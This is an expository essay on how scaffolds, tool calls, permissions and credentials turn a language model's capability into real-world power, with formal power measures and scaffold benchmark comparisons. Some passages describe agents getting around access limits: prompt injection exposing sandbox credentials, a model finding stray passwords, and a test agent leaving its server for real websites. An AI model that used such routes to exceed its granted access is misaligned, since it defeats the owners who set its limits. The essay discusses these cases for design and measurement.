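# How scaffolding, tools and permissions turn AI model capability into real-world power

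## What stands between a model's output and an effect in the world

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. AI agents can do all three because software around the model acts on its output, and somebody has given that software access to mailboxes, accounts and machines. How much an AI system can change in the world therefore depends on both the model and the software and access around it. Often a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, while a bank, a shop or a single programmer decides what to connect it to. People can limit a system's power by limiting its access if most of that power comes from the connections, but this will do less if most of it comes from the model, particularly if a capable system can find ways around the limits.

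The *model* is the trained network alone, defined by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It only maps an input to an output. The *scaffold* (many engineers say harness) is the software that runs the model in a loop, feeds it text, reads its output and executes its actions. A *tool* is an operation the scaffold offers the model, such as a web search or a file edit. An *agent* is a model with a scaffold and tools, pursuing a task over several steps.

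Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven scaffolds, most of them for agents that write software. The smallest has about 100 lines of Python and the largest have about a million lines of code. The developers of each scaffold made some choice about the same seven things: the loop, the link to the model, tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend the scaffold. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which only about 1.6% of the code was AI decision logic. That figure doesn't measure the model's share of the agent's ability, because the code doesn't include the model's weights.

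### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that one item in a $120 order arrived broken, and under the shop's policy the right response is to pay back $40. The shop's developers have already described a refund tool: a name, a sentence on when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes. The scaffold sends this description to the model together with the customer's message. Then:

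1. The model emits a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names the refund tool and fills in its arguments (the order number, $40).
2. The scaffold parses the call. It separates the name from the arguments, checks them against the schema and finds the matching function.
3. A permission check runs. A *permission* is a rule that decides which actions an agent may take, on what, and with whose approval. This shop might let refunds under $50 through and hold larger ones for an employee.
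4. The scaffold, or a service beside it, attaches a *credential*: a password, token or key that makes another system accept the request as authorised.
5. The payment company's server checks the request and changes its records. The money moves here and nowhere earlier.
6. The server's reply returns to the scaffold, which adds it to the conversation and runs the model again. The model produces either another tool call or a closing message to the customer.

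According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's code performs the operation (for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do), and the model receives only the schema and the result, never the tool's code. This loop repeats as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of them. Bolin adds that the main output is often the changed files on the user's machine rather than the closing message. In the refund example, the effect is likewise in the payment company's records, and "your money is on its way" is separate text that may or may not be true.

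Small choices in a tool's design change what a model can do with it. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in values the code already has. For example, if the customer picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should supply the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents the model from refunding the wrong order.

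Many tools run on other companies' servers, and a common format saves developers from writing a new connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard for this that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A scaffold asks a server for its list of tools, then calls one by sending its name and arguments. Since the July 2026 revision, every request also carries the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. The payment company Stripe runs an MCP server, which Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes as a way for agents to interact with Stripe's systems.

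### Taking the links away

Without the tool, the model can still describe the $40 refund. According to Granados (2026), the model then usually suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one by one. The customer may well get the money, but the work moves at an employee's pace, and an employee sees every step. Without the scaffold, the tool call has no effect because no program reads it.

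Removing the permission check, unlike removing the other parts, gives the agent more reach. Without the check, whatever amount the model puts in the call goes straight to the payment company. A shop might rely instead on a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never refund more than $50". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes such an instruction as a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent's code can read, change or contact) as a boundary. An instruction works only by influencing the model's output. If the model outputs a call for $400 anyway, the instruction has failed, but a rule in the scaffold can still stop the payment.

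The Model Context Protocol leaves much of the control over tool calls to the people who build on it. Its tools specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny tool calls. It does require servers to validate inputs and control access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues for keeping three decisions separate: the model proposes an action, the harness applies a policy, and the outside service gives or refuses final authorisation. A well-formed call may still be one that the outside service, such as a shop, does not want.

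A payment company's server rejects an AI agent's refund request if the agent lacks the required credential. According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), a request with no token gets a 401 error and a pointer to where the client can ask for one. A request whose token covers too little gets a 403 error that ideally names the missing scope (the kind of access the token lacks). Dissanayaka stresses that the token lends the agent the account owner's authority, limited in scope and time, and never gives the agent authority of its own. The owner can choose how much access to grant through settings. A tutorial from VIPS explains that an agent can refund a Stripe charge only if its key includes write access to refunds, and advises letting the agent draft the refund and an employee execute it.

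If the outside system is down or rejects the request, the model receives an error and can try again with different arguments. A missing result is harder to handle. If the connection drops after the payment company has paid the $40, the scaffold can't distinguish this from a failed payment, so a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the standard remedy. The client attaches a unique key to the request, Stripe stores the first outcome under that key, and any repeat with the same key returns the stored outcome without a second payment. This protects the shop only if its scaffold reuses the key. If the model makes a new tool call and the scaffold generates a new key for it, Stripe treats the call as a separate request.

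An agent's mistake, such as a wrong refund, may need to be corrected or challenged afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows an action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (an affected person's ability to challenge what the agent did). Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, forty clearly showed how tools mediate action, six showed where a checkpoint sits, two showed how to recover from an error and one showed how to contest it. These counts cover only what outsiders can see, and unpublished controls may exist. Still, someone judging an agent from public material will learn far more about its capabilities than about how to reverse its actions.

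### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace the effects of AI systems back through their causes. Effects follow from a system's behaviour, meaning what it outputs and in what context. Behaviour depends on the system's capabilities, its propensities (which of the things it could do it tends to do), and its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it, such as internet access. Capabilities and propensities come from the network's internal structure, which learning produces from computing power and data. Further back are human decisions about training, deployment and security, and behind those are the institutions and rules under which developers work.

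The affordances are where the refund example has been all along, and they lead Sharkey and colleagues to split "capability" into three:

- *Absolute capability* is what a system could do given any set of affordances. A model in cold storage, on a disk that no computer is running, is still absolutely capable of being a chatbot.
- *Contextual capability* is what a system can do now with the affordances it has. The stored model cannot chat. A running model with no internet connection cannot browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
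- *Reachable capability* is what a system can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it stands. The example in the paper is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, with a browser, find a calculator on the web. (Newer models do not need the calculator. The example shows its age.)

In Sharkey and colleagues' framework, giving a model more affordances, such as tools, raises its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. They therefore want auditors to examine changes in access as well as new models.

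Suppose the shop's agent has a token that does not cover refunds. Issuing refunds is within its absolute capability but outside its contextual capability. Whether refunds are reachable depends on details outside the model. If the 403 error names the missing scope, the client can request it, and the owner may click "approve" without reading the request. A file that the agent can open may also contain a key with wider access.

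The line between contextual and reachable capability is blurry because it depends on how long a period counts as "now". An agent with an open browser, for example, is arguably only two clicks from having a calculator. Affordances can also change absolute capability. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system, so a scaffold that connects a tool and adds a page of instructions for using it changes both the system's access and its ability. This makes weights and deployment harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Testing doesn't resolve the problem, because a test can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one.

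### The configured system

Zhu and Cai start from the whole arrangement, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, in which they include memory, tool descriptions, retries and credential handling. E is the environment, with its state, the actions it allows and their consequences. U is the user or institution that delegates authority. In the refund case, U is the shop and not the customer, even though the customer's words go into the model and the customer's money is at stake. Zhu and Cai deliberately leave affected people out of the formula because they can suffer consequences without having delegated anything.

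They describe S along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | Recommends a refund | Makes reversible changes after approval | Changes state directly |
| Temporal persistence | One response | A task over many steps, which can pause and resume | Recurring duties across episodes |
| Environmental coupling | A test copy that anyone can reset | A bounded live service | Shared social or physical surroundings, hard to reverse |

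A system can rank high on one of these and low on another, and none of them measures intelligence. A weak model may hold broad credentials that a strong one lacks, because an account owner grants access separately from training, usually later and for convenience. In Dissanayaka's walkthrough, the server checks whether the token is valid, which server it is for, what scope it carries and whether local policy allows the call, but not how competent the model is. Benchmark scores don't measure access either. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a model can do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants credentials too broadly.

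A product's authority can also change without any change to its model's weights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code is read-only by default and asks for approval before it edits files or runs commands. With automatic approval on, it takes many steps without asking. The index therefore gives it a range of autonomy levels, the lowest of which is close to that of a simple chatbot.

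A model's behaviour may also change with its configuration. Many safety tests describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave, because the agent gets long, messy inputs, can take far more actions and sees the result of each one. They call their case preliminary, but it seems right that asking a model whether it would issue a refund is a different test from giving it a refund tool.

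"A better agent" can therefore mean different things. Zhu and Cai distinguish policy competence (better choices under a fixed interface), action coverage (more tools and systems within reach) and assurance (better authorisation, checking and recovery). In the evidence they reviewed, developers documented policy competence and action coverage more often than assurance.

### Real-world power and coupling strength

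*Real-world power* is the range and importance of the outcomes that a deployed system can bring about. A system can have one without the other. An agent that can edit any page of a company's internal wiki can bring about many outcomes, all of them trivial, while an agent that can operate one valve in a chemical plant can cause serious harm despite its narrow range. The shop's agent has little of either, since it can only pay small sums to people who have already bought something. Anyone designing a formal measure of power has to decide how to weigh range against importance.

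*Coupling strength* is how far a gain in model capability becomes a gain in real-world power. (Zhu and Cai's "environmental coupling" is different and refers to how directly actions affect live systems.) A much better model in the refund agent will misjudge fewer claims, but the $50 limit stays the same, so coupling is weak. If the same two models had a command line, a browser and an unrestricted payment key, the better one could finish jobs that the weaker one would abandon halfway, and nearly every gain in ability would let the system do something new to the shop.

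Permissions limit the real-world power a model gains from its capability only as long as the model can't get around them. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when they built a hosting service for agents. In their first design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads) could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that the obvious fix, giving the tokens a narrow scope, relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with a limited token, and that models keep getting smarter. The engineers instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For outside tools, a vault now holds the tokens and a separate proxy attaches them to each call, so neither the model nor the harness handles them.

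## How to measure power, and how to divide it between model and access

Two formal measures of power, empowerment and POWER, differ in what counts as a separate outcome and how much weight each outcome gets. Both are older than today's language model agents, and both assume an agent makes the best possible use of its actions. That assumption matters a great deal when dividing power between model and access.

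### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that would suit any animal or robot. One of their examples is the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves does better on average. Counting moves is too crude, though, because several moves may have the same result. They therefore treated the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in bits:

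Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of n actions the agent takes from now on, S is its sensor reading n steps later, and p(a) is the probability that it picks the particular sequence a. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading carries, on average, about which sequence the agent picked:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The sum runs over every sequence a and every reading s. p(s|a) is the probability of reading s after sequence a, and p(s) is the probability of s averaged over all sequences. If actions make no difference, the two are equal, so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. "Max" means the calculation uses the p(a) that makes I(A; S) largest.

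Suppose a database has eight records, each holding a 0 or a 1. An agent with read-only access has 0 bits of empowerment over the records because it can't change them. A second agent can flip one record per step or do nothing. After three steps, it can have changed no records (1 way), one record (8 ways), two (28 ways) or three (56 ways), which makes 93 possible states. Each action has a certain result, so the best p(a) makes all 93 states equally likely, and the empowerment is log₂ 93, or about 6.5 bits. A permission rule that allowed only one flip per session would leave 9 possible states, or about 3.2 bits. With eight steps and no such rule, the agent could reach all 256 states, or 8 bits.

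The read-only agent's figure of zero depends on measuring the records themselves. Klyubin and colleagues instead measured what the agent senses. A read-only agent that can choose which record to open controls what it sees next, so by their definition it may have positive empowerment. An editing agent that could see only one of the eight records would have at most 1 bit, whatever it did to the other seven. Their definition makes sense for a robot learning to use its body. But when an agent has access to a company's accounts, the changes it can't see matter as much as the ones it can, so the measure should cover the state of the accounts.

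### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of them, and they describe the world as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. Then

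POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent starts in state s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could collect from s. R(s) is subtracted because the agent has no control over where it starts. The analyst chooses a distribution of reward functions, and E is the average over that distribution. The fraction in front makes the total roughly an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

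Suppose the analyst draws a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the database's 256 states, independently and uniformly. A patient editing agent heads for the best state and stays there. The highest of 256 draws averages 256/257, so the agent's POWER is about 0.996. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, when it can reach nine states, and the best of nine averages 0.9. An agent that can flip only one particular record can reach two states, and the better of two averages 2/3.

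The read-only agent gets 1/2 even though it controls nothing, because the state it is stuck in is worth 1/2 on average. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires that a power measure capture steering rather than luck, and that it not depend on a distribution over rewards. POWER fails the second condition by construction. To separate steering from luck, it is safer to look at differences in POWER (here, how far an agent is above the read-only 1/2) than at the raw score.

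Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all the reward on a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore prove that under most distributions a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, and that for most reward functions an optimal agent keeps its options open.

### Important and unimportant states

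Suppose seven of the eight records hold display settings and the eighth authorises a payment. An agent that can flip only the display settings can reach 64 states in three steps, or 6 bits, while one that can flip only the payment record can reach two states, or 1 bit. The harmless agent therefore scores much higher on empowerment than the agent that can authorise a payment.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this gap can be as large as one likes. In their example a robot can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that serve none of the person's four possible goals. The other lets the person attain whichever of the four goals they hold. The board scores 9 bits and the useful interface 3.70, so a robot that maximised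 the person's empowerment would hand over the board. (The board's score is high partly because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths and not just end states. By that method the editing agent in the database has 9.5 bits instead of 6.5, so a figure in bits means little unless the method comes with it.)

They also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals and there were no useless switches. They compared empowerment with how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from the outcome. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8% of the environments.

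POWER accounts for importance through the reward distribution. If rewards depend only on the payment record, the agent that can flip it gets 2/3 and the agent with the seven display settings gets 1/2, the same as read-only. The order is now sensible, but only because the analyst decided beforehand that the payment matters. Treating all states alike is also a judgement about importance, and a poor one, so I don't see how any formula could avoid this step.

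### From ideal use to actual use

Both definitions contain a maximum. Empowerment uses the best p(a), and POWER uses the best policy for each reward function. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* (2013) that the best p(a) is used to find the capacity of the channel and doesn't describe how an empowerment-driven agent acts.

Empowerment therefore measures access alone, not the model's competence. It depends on p(s|a), that is, on what the tools and permissions do when the agent uses them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) deliberately treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment. A weak model and a strong one with the same tools and the same possible outputs have exactly the same empowerment.

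POWER has the same gap, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win. Software agents face a similar case at a login page. If an agent can type any string into the password box, the optimal policy types the right password. An ideal-use measure therefore counts the agent as able to log in to any account with a guessable password, even if it doesn't know the password.

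To fix this, they replace the optimal policy with pol, a function that takes a reward function and returns the best policy the agent knows. They apply it to a small world with five final states. The agent starts with an astronomically large number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, it can easily reach either of two final states. On the right there are three. Only one action leads to the first, only one other leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. If rewards are uniform, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. One that has explored for a while can reach three final states and gets 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 5/6.

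Going right gives the all-knowing agent more power (three final states against two), while going left gives more to the agent that has only explored (two against one). So the same access can give more or less power depending on who holds it, and even the ranking of two positions can flip. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to people, scoring a person's power by the discounted probability of attaining each possible goal, under a model of how that person behaves.

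### Estimates for language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also dropped the maximum from empowerment in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's action in a state and a later state, averaged over the states the agent actually visits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. They hypothesised that this measure tracks general ability, based partly on a result in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) that empowerment gives a lower bound on expected reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states.

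An action's influence is hard to estimate from text because different wordings can describe the same state. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state, but a program that counts distinct strings would count two. Song and colleagues therefore convert each observation and action into a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. They then train two scoring functions, one that rates how well a later observation fits the current observation, and one that rates how well it fits the current observation and the action together. If knowing the action makes it easier to tell the real later observation from samples taken from other runs, the action had influence. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of that influence.

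The first tests used two games with known answers, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the observations were reworded, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 on the puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for the method.

The games also let the researchers compare the agents' actual use of the available moves with ideal use. When the researchers added boxes or disks, the rules stayed the same but the agents became less able to exploit them. Their effective empowerment fell further below the channel capacity, and their rewards fell too. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle, with the same weights and legal moves.

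Results on more realistic tasks are mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all well behind current models) on WebArena, a set of test websites. Empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. They were unrelated on the shopping site, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Pooled over all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

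They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with tools. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74). On retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the order reversed. The small models made many different invalid tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, and the estimator counted that variety as influence.

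Another failure seems to me more interesting than Song and colleagues suggest. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment but poor results. In 40% of its runs, it left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit. The high score is wrong as a measure of skill at the task, but useful as a warning that an agent has more reach than its testers intended. However, the estimator works from what the agent observes, so it can't distinguish opening many pages from changing anything on them, which was also the problem with the read-only agent.

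The login experiment comes closest to measuring access. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page, where an agent could find them by exploring. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini both failed. The estimator scored typing valid login details at 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones at −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The estimator had no input marking logins as important, which suggests that a monitor could flag such moments without a list of them.

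Dropping the maximum creates another problem. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the action carries no information and effective empowerment there is zero, however large the consequences. An agent that reliably pays the same invoice every morning would score zero. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents many different goals so that their actions vary, but the score then depends on the mix of goals as well as on the model and its access. Turner and colleagues' version with pol avoids the problem by matching each policy with the goal it is meant to serve, but I know of no one who has estimated it for a language model agent with real accounts.

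### Dividing a gain between model and access

Suppose, despite all this, that a company has a power score it trusts. It tests a weak and a strong model, each with narrow and with wide access. The numbers are invented:

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5 | 15 |
| Strong model | 10 | 60 |

The score rises by 55 from the weakest system to the strongest, whichever upgrade comes first, but the model's share of that gain depends on the order. If the company upgrades the model first, the model adds 5 and the wider access then adds 50, so access gets 91% of the credit. If it widens access first, access adds 10 and the model then adds 45, so the model gets 82%.

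The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the orders. For a component i among n components,

φᵢ = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of the other components, k is the number of components in S, and v is the system's score with a given set of components in place. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much the score rises when i is added to S. With two components, each order has weight 1/2, so the model gets (5 + 45) / 2 = 25 and access gets (10 + 50) / 2 = 30.

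The *interaction* is the part of the gain that appears only when the model and access both change, which here is 60 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 40. Epidemiologists use the same contrast for two exposures, as *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) explains. Of the total gain of 55, 5 comes from the model alone, 10 from access alone and 40 from the combination. The Shapley value gives half of the 40 to each side, which is a fair convention, though nothing about the system makes half the right fraction.

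The interaction is also related to coupling strength. A better model adds 5 with narrow access and 45 with wide access, and the interaction is the difference, 40. Model and access are *complements* here, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other.

In real agents, too, the effect of scaffolding can depend on the model. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) found that adding a self-review step to a tool-using agent hurt a small model and helped a larger one.

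### Why the share has no single answer

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper on genes and environment, uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Model and access are like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, because a model without access changes no accounts and access without a model does nothing. Since each scores zero alone, the Shapley value gives each exactly half of the final score. The split is the same for a refund assistant and an agent that runs a bank, so it gives no information about any particular system.

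A more modest starting point, as in the table, avoids the zeros, but then the answer depends on which starting point is chosen. If "no access" replaces "narrow access", both scores in that column become 0 and the model's Shapley share falls from 45% to 37.5%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, had to make a similar choice when they split agents into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama3-8B, in all four places and swapped in the model under test in each of the 16 possible combinations. Their values therefore measure what the model under test adds over Llama3-8B.

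The results also depend on the scale. If the scores in the table were counts of reachable states, we could just as naturally state them in bits, and the model's Shapley share would then be 42%. If the last cell held 30 instead of 60, the strong model would double the score under either kind of access, so there would be no interaction in ratios but still an interaction of 10 in differences.

Another common approach is to remove one component and measure the loss. Going back to the weak model removes 45 of the full system's 60 points, or 75%, and going back to narrow access removes 50, or 83%. Together these shares add up to 158%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes the same problem for causes of disease, whose separate shares can add up to more than 100%.

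Lewontin's second argument is about comparisons across a population. If every company in a survey gives its agents wide access, all the differences in power between those agents come from their models, and if every company uses the same model, they all come from access. Neither result shows what would happen if someone changed the factor that didn't vary. In genetics, a trait with a heritability of 1.0 can still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, even if all the differences in a survey come from models, a permission rule could still take the strong model from 60 to 10.

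We can read the effect of a particular change from the table without deciding what share of the power is due to deployment. A developer about to release the strong model to customers who already grant wide access should expect a gain of 45. A bank that already runs the strong model and is considering narrowing the model's access should expect a loss of 50.

The bank's number relies on the cell for the strong model with narrow access, which is also the hardest one to measure. Suppose the strong model can find a stray password and get around the restriction, so the cell should hold 50 instead of 10. The interaction is then 60 − 50 − 15 + 5 = 0, so order no longer matters and the only split is 45 points for the model and 10 for access. The bank's restriction would then remove only 10 points of power.

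## Scaffolds: how much performance comes from the software around the model

A company can improve an agent by rewriting its scaffold, the software that runs the model, without improving the model or widening the agent's access. To measure how much this helps, researchers run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Some have found differences of 28 percentage points or more, and others have found almost none.

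Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmark accuracy measures an agent's competence but not its power, which also depends on what the agent can access.

### What a scaffold does

Many agents run on ReAct, which adds a step to the loop in the refund example. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the method, which treats the model's written reasoning as one more kind of action. Before a tool call, the model writes a thought, such as "the figure should be in the ministry's annual report". As *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) explains, a thought only updates the context, which holds the task and every earlier thought, action and result. The tool call and its result follow as before, and the next pass begins with another thought.

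METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses ReAct for many of its tests. For others it uses a scaffold of its own called Triframe, which holds a vote before every action:

1. An advisor subagent (a separate run of the model with its own instructions) suggests a strategy.
2. Several actor subagents propose possible next actions.
3. Several rater subagents compare all the proposals.
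4. The scaffold executes only the proposal with the highest rating.

A single action in Triframe therefore takes many calls to the model. Scaffolds also manage what the model reads. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long task the scaffold has to shorten or drop older material. Many scaffolds keep a to-do list for the model and retry failed calls.

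In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these components one at a time. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and little else, and ran it on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, with a working copy of the original to experiment on. The table shows how the score changed, in percentage points, for two models.

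| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents for jobs specific to the task, such as comparing outputs with the original's | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Subagents for general roles, such as architecture or testing | lower | lower |
| A to-do list | slightly higher | slightly higher |
| Written instructions that the model loads when it needs them | higher | higher, by more |
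| Compression of older context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of these together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Compression cut the text the models had to read by 54% and 77%, but it probably also removed requirements that the agents needed later.

The full set of components changed how often the agents ran the original program. On one task, the plain agent ran it 133 times, and the agent's own version then passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. On another task, the components raised the number of runs from 3 to 45, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

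### Scaffolding as saved training compute

Gains like these are hard to compare, because five points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain benchmark score with some enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

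They applied this to published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming problems, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

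The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds. Each figure also applies to only one benchmark. Extra training compute tends to help with almost everything, but a tool may help with only one kind of task, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

Whatever the exact figures for these improvements, many more people can make them than can train a model. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could pay, whereas fine-tuning a model for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. They suggested that developers use a "safety buffer" and apply protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, since somebody may later close the gap with a better scaffold.

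### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is one of the more careful recent comparisons of scaffolds. Starace published the hypotheses and study design before collecting data, then tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The questions covered two levels of difficulty. Each model ran in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-actor-rater design in which one role reviews another's progress, and a design that writes a full plan before executing it. The plan called for each model to attempt each question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

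The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the software connecting the scaffold to Anthropic's servers. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools. The ReAct version had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Those two gave Opus nearly equal gains, so much of the 28 points may have come from the tools and little from the shape of the loop. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may help less when the model already plans without it.

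Some gaps between scaffolds are even larger. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, solving 100%, compared with 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

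The logs help explain GPT-5.4's poor result. In CORE-Agent, it read answers off images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did this after giving up on the paper's code, and across the models these fallback readings were right only about half the time. Scaffolds in which the model diagnosed and repaired errors had a 95% success rate, compared with 68% for those in which it rewrote the code from scratch.

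Public leaderboards cover many more combinations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited entries to SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. To separate the two influences, they fitted

score = μ + α(scaffold) + β(model)

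where μ is a constant, α is what a scaffold adds and β is what a model adds. From worst to best, the scaffold effects covered 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9.

Those two numbers are unreliable. The fit uses 20 averages, from 10 scaffolds and 7 models, to estimate 16 free quantities, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The formula also assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model, which the rest of the audit contradicts. In six of nine tests, one scaffold's advantage over another depended significantly on the model. Two scaffolds, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, ranked in the opposite order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o.

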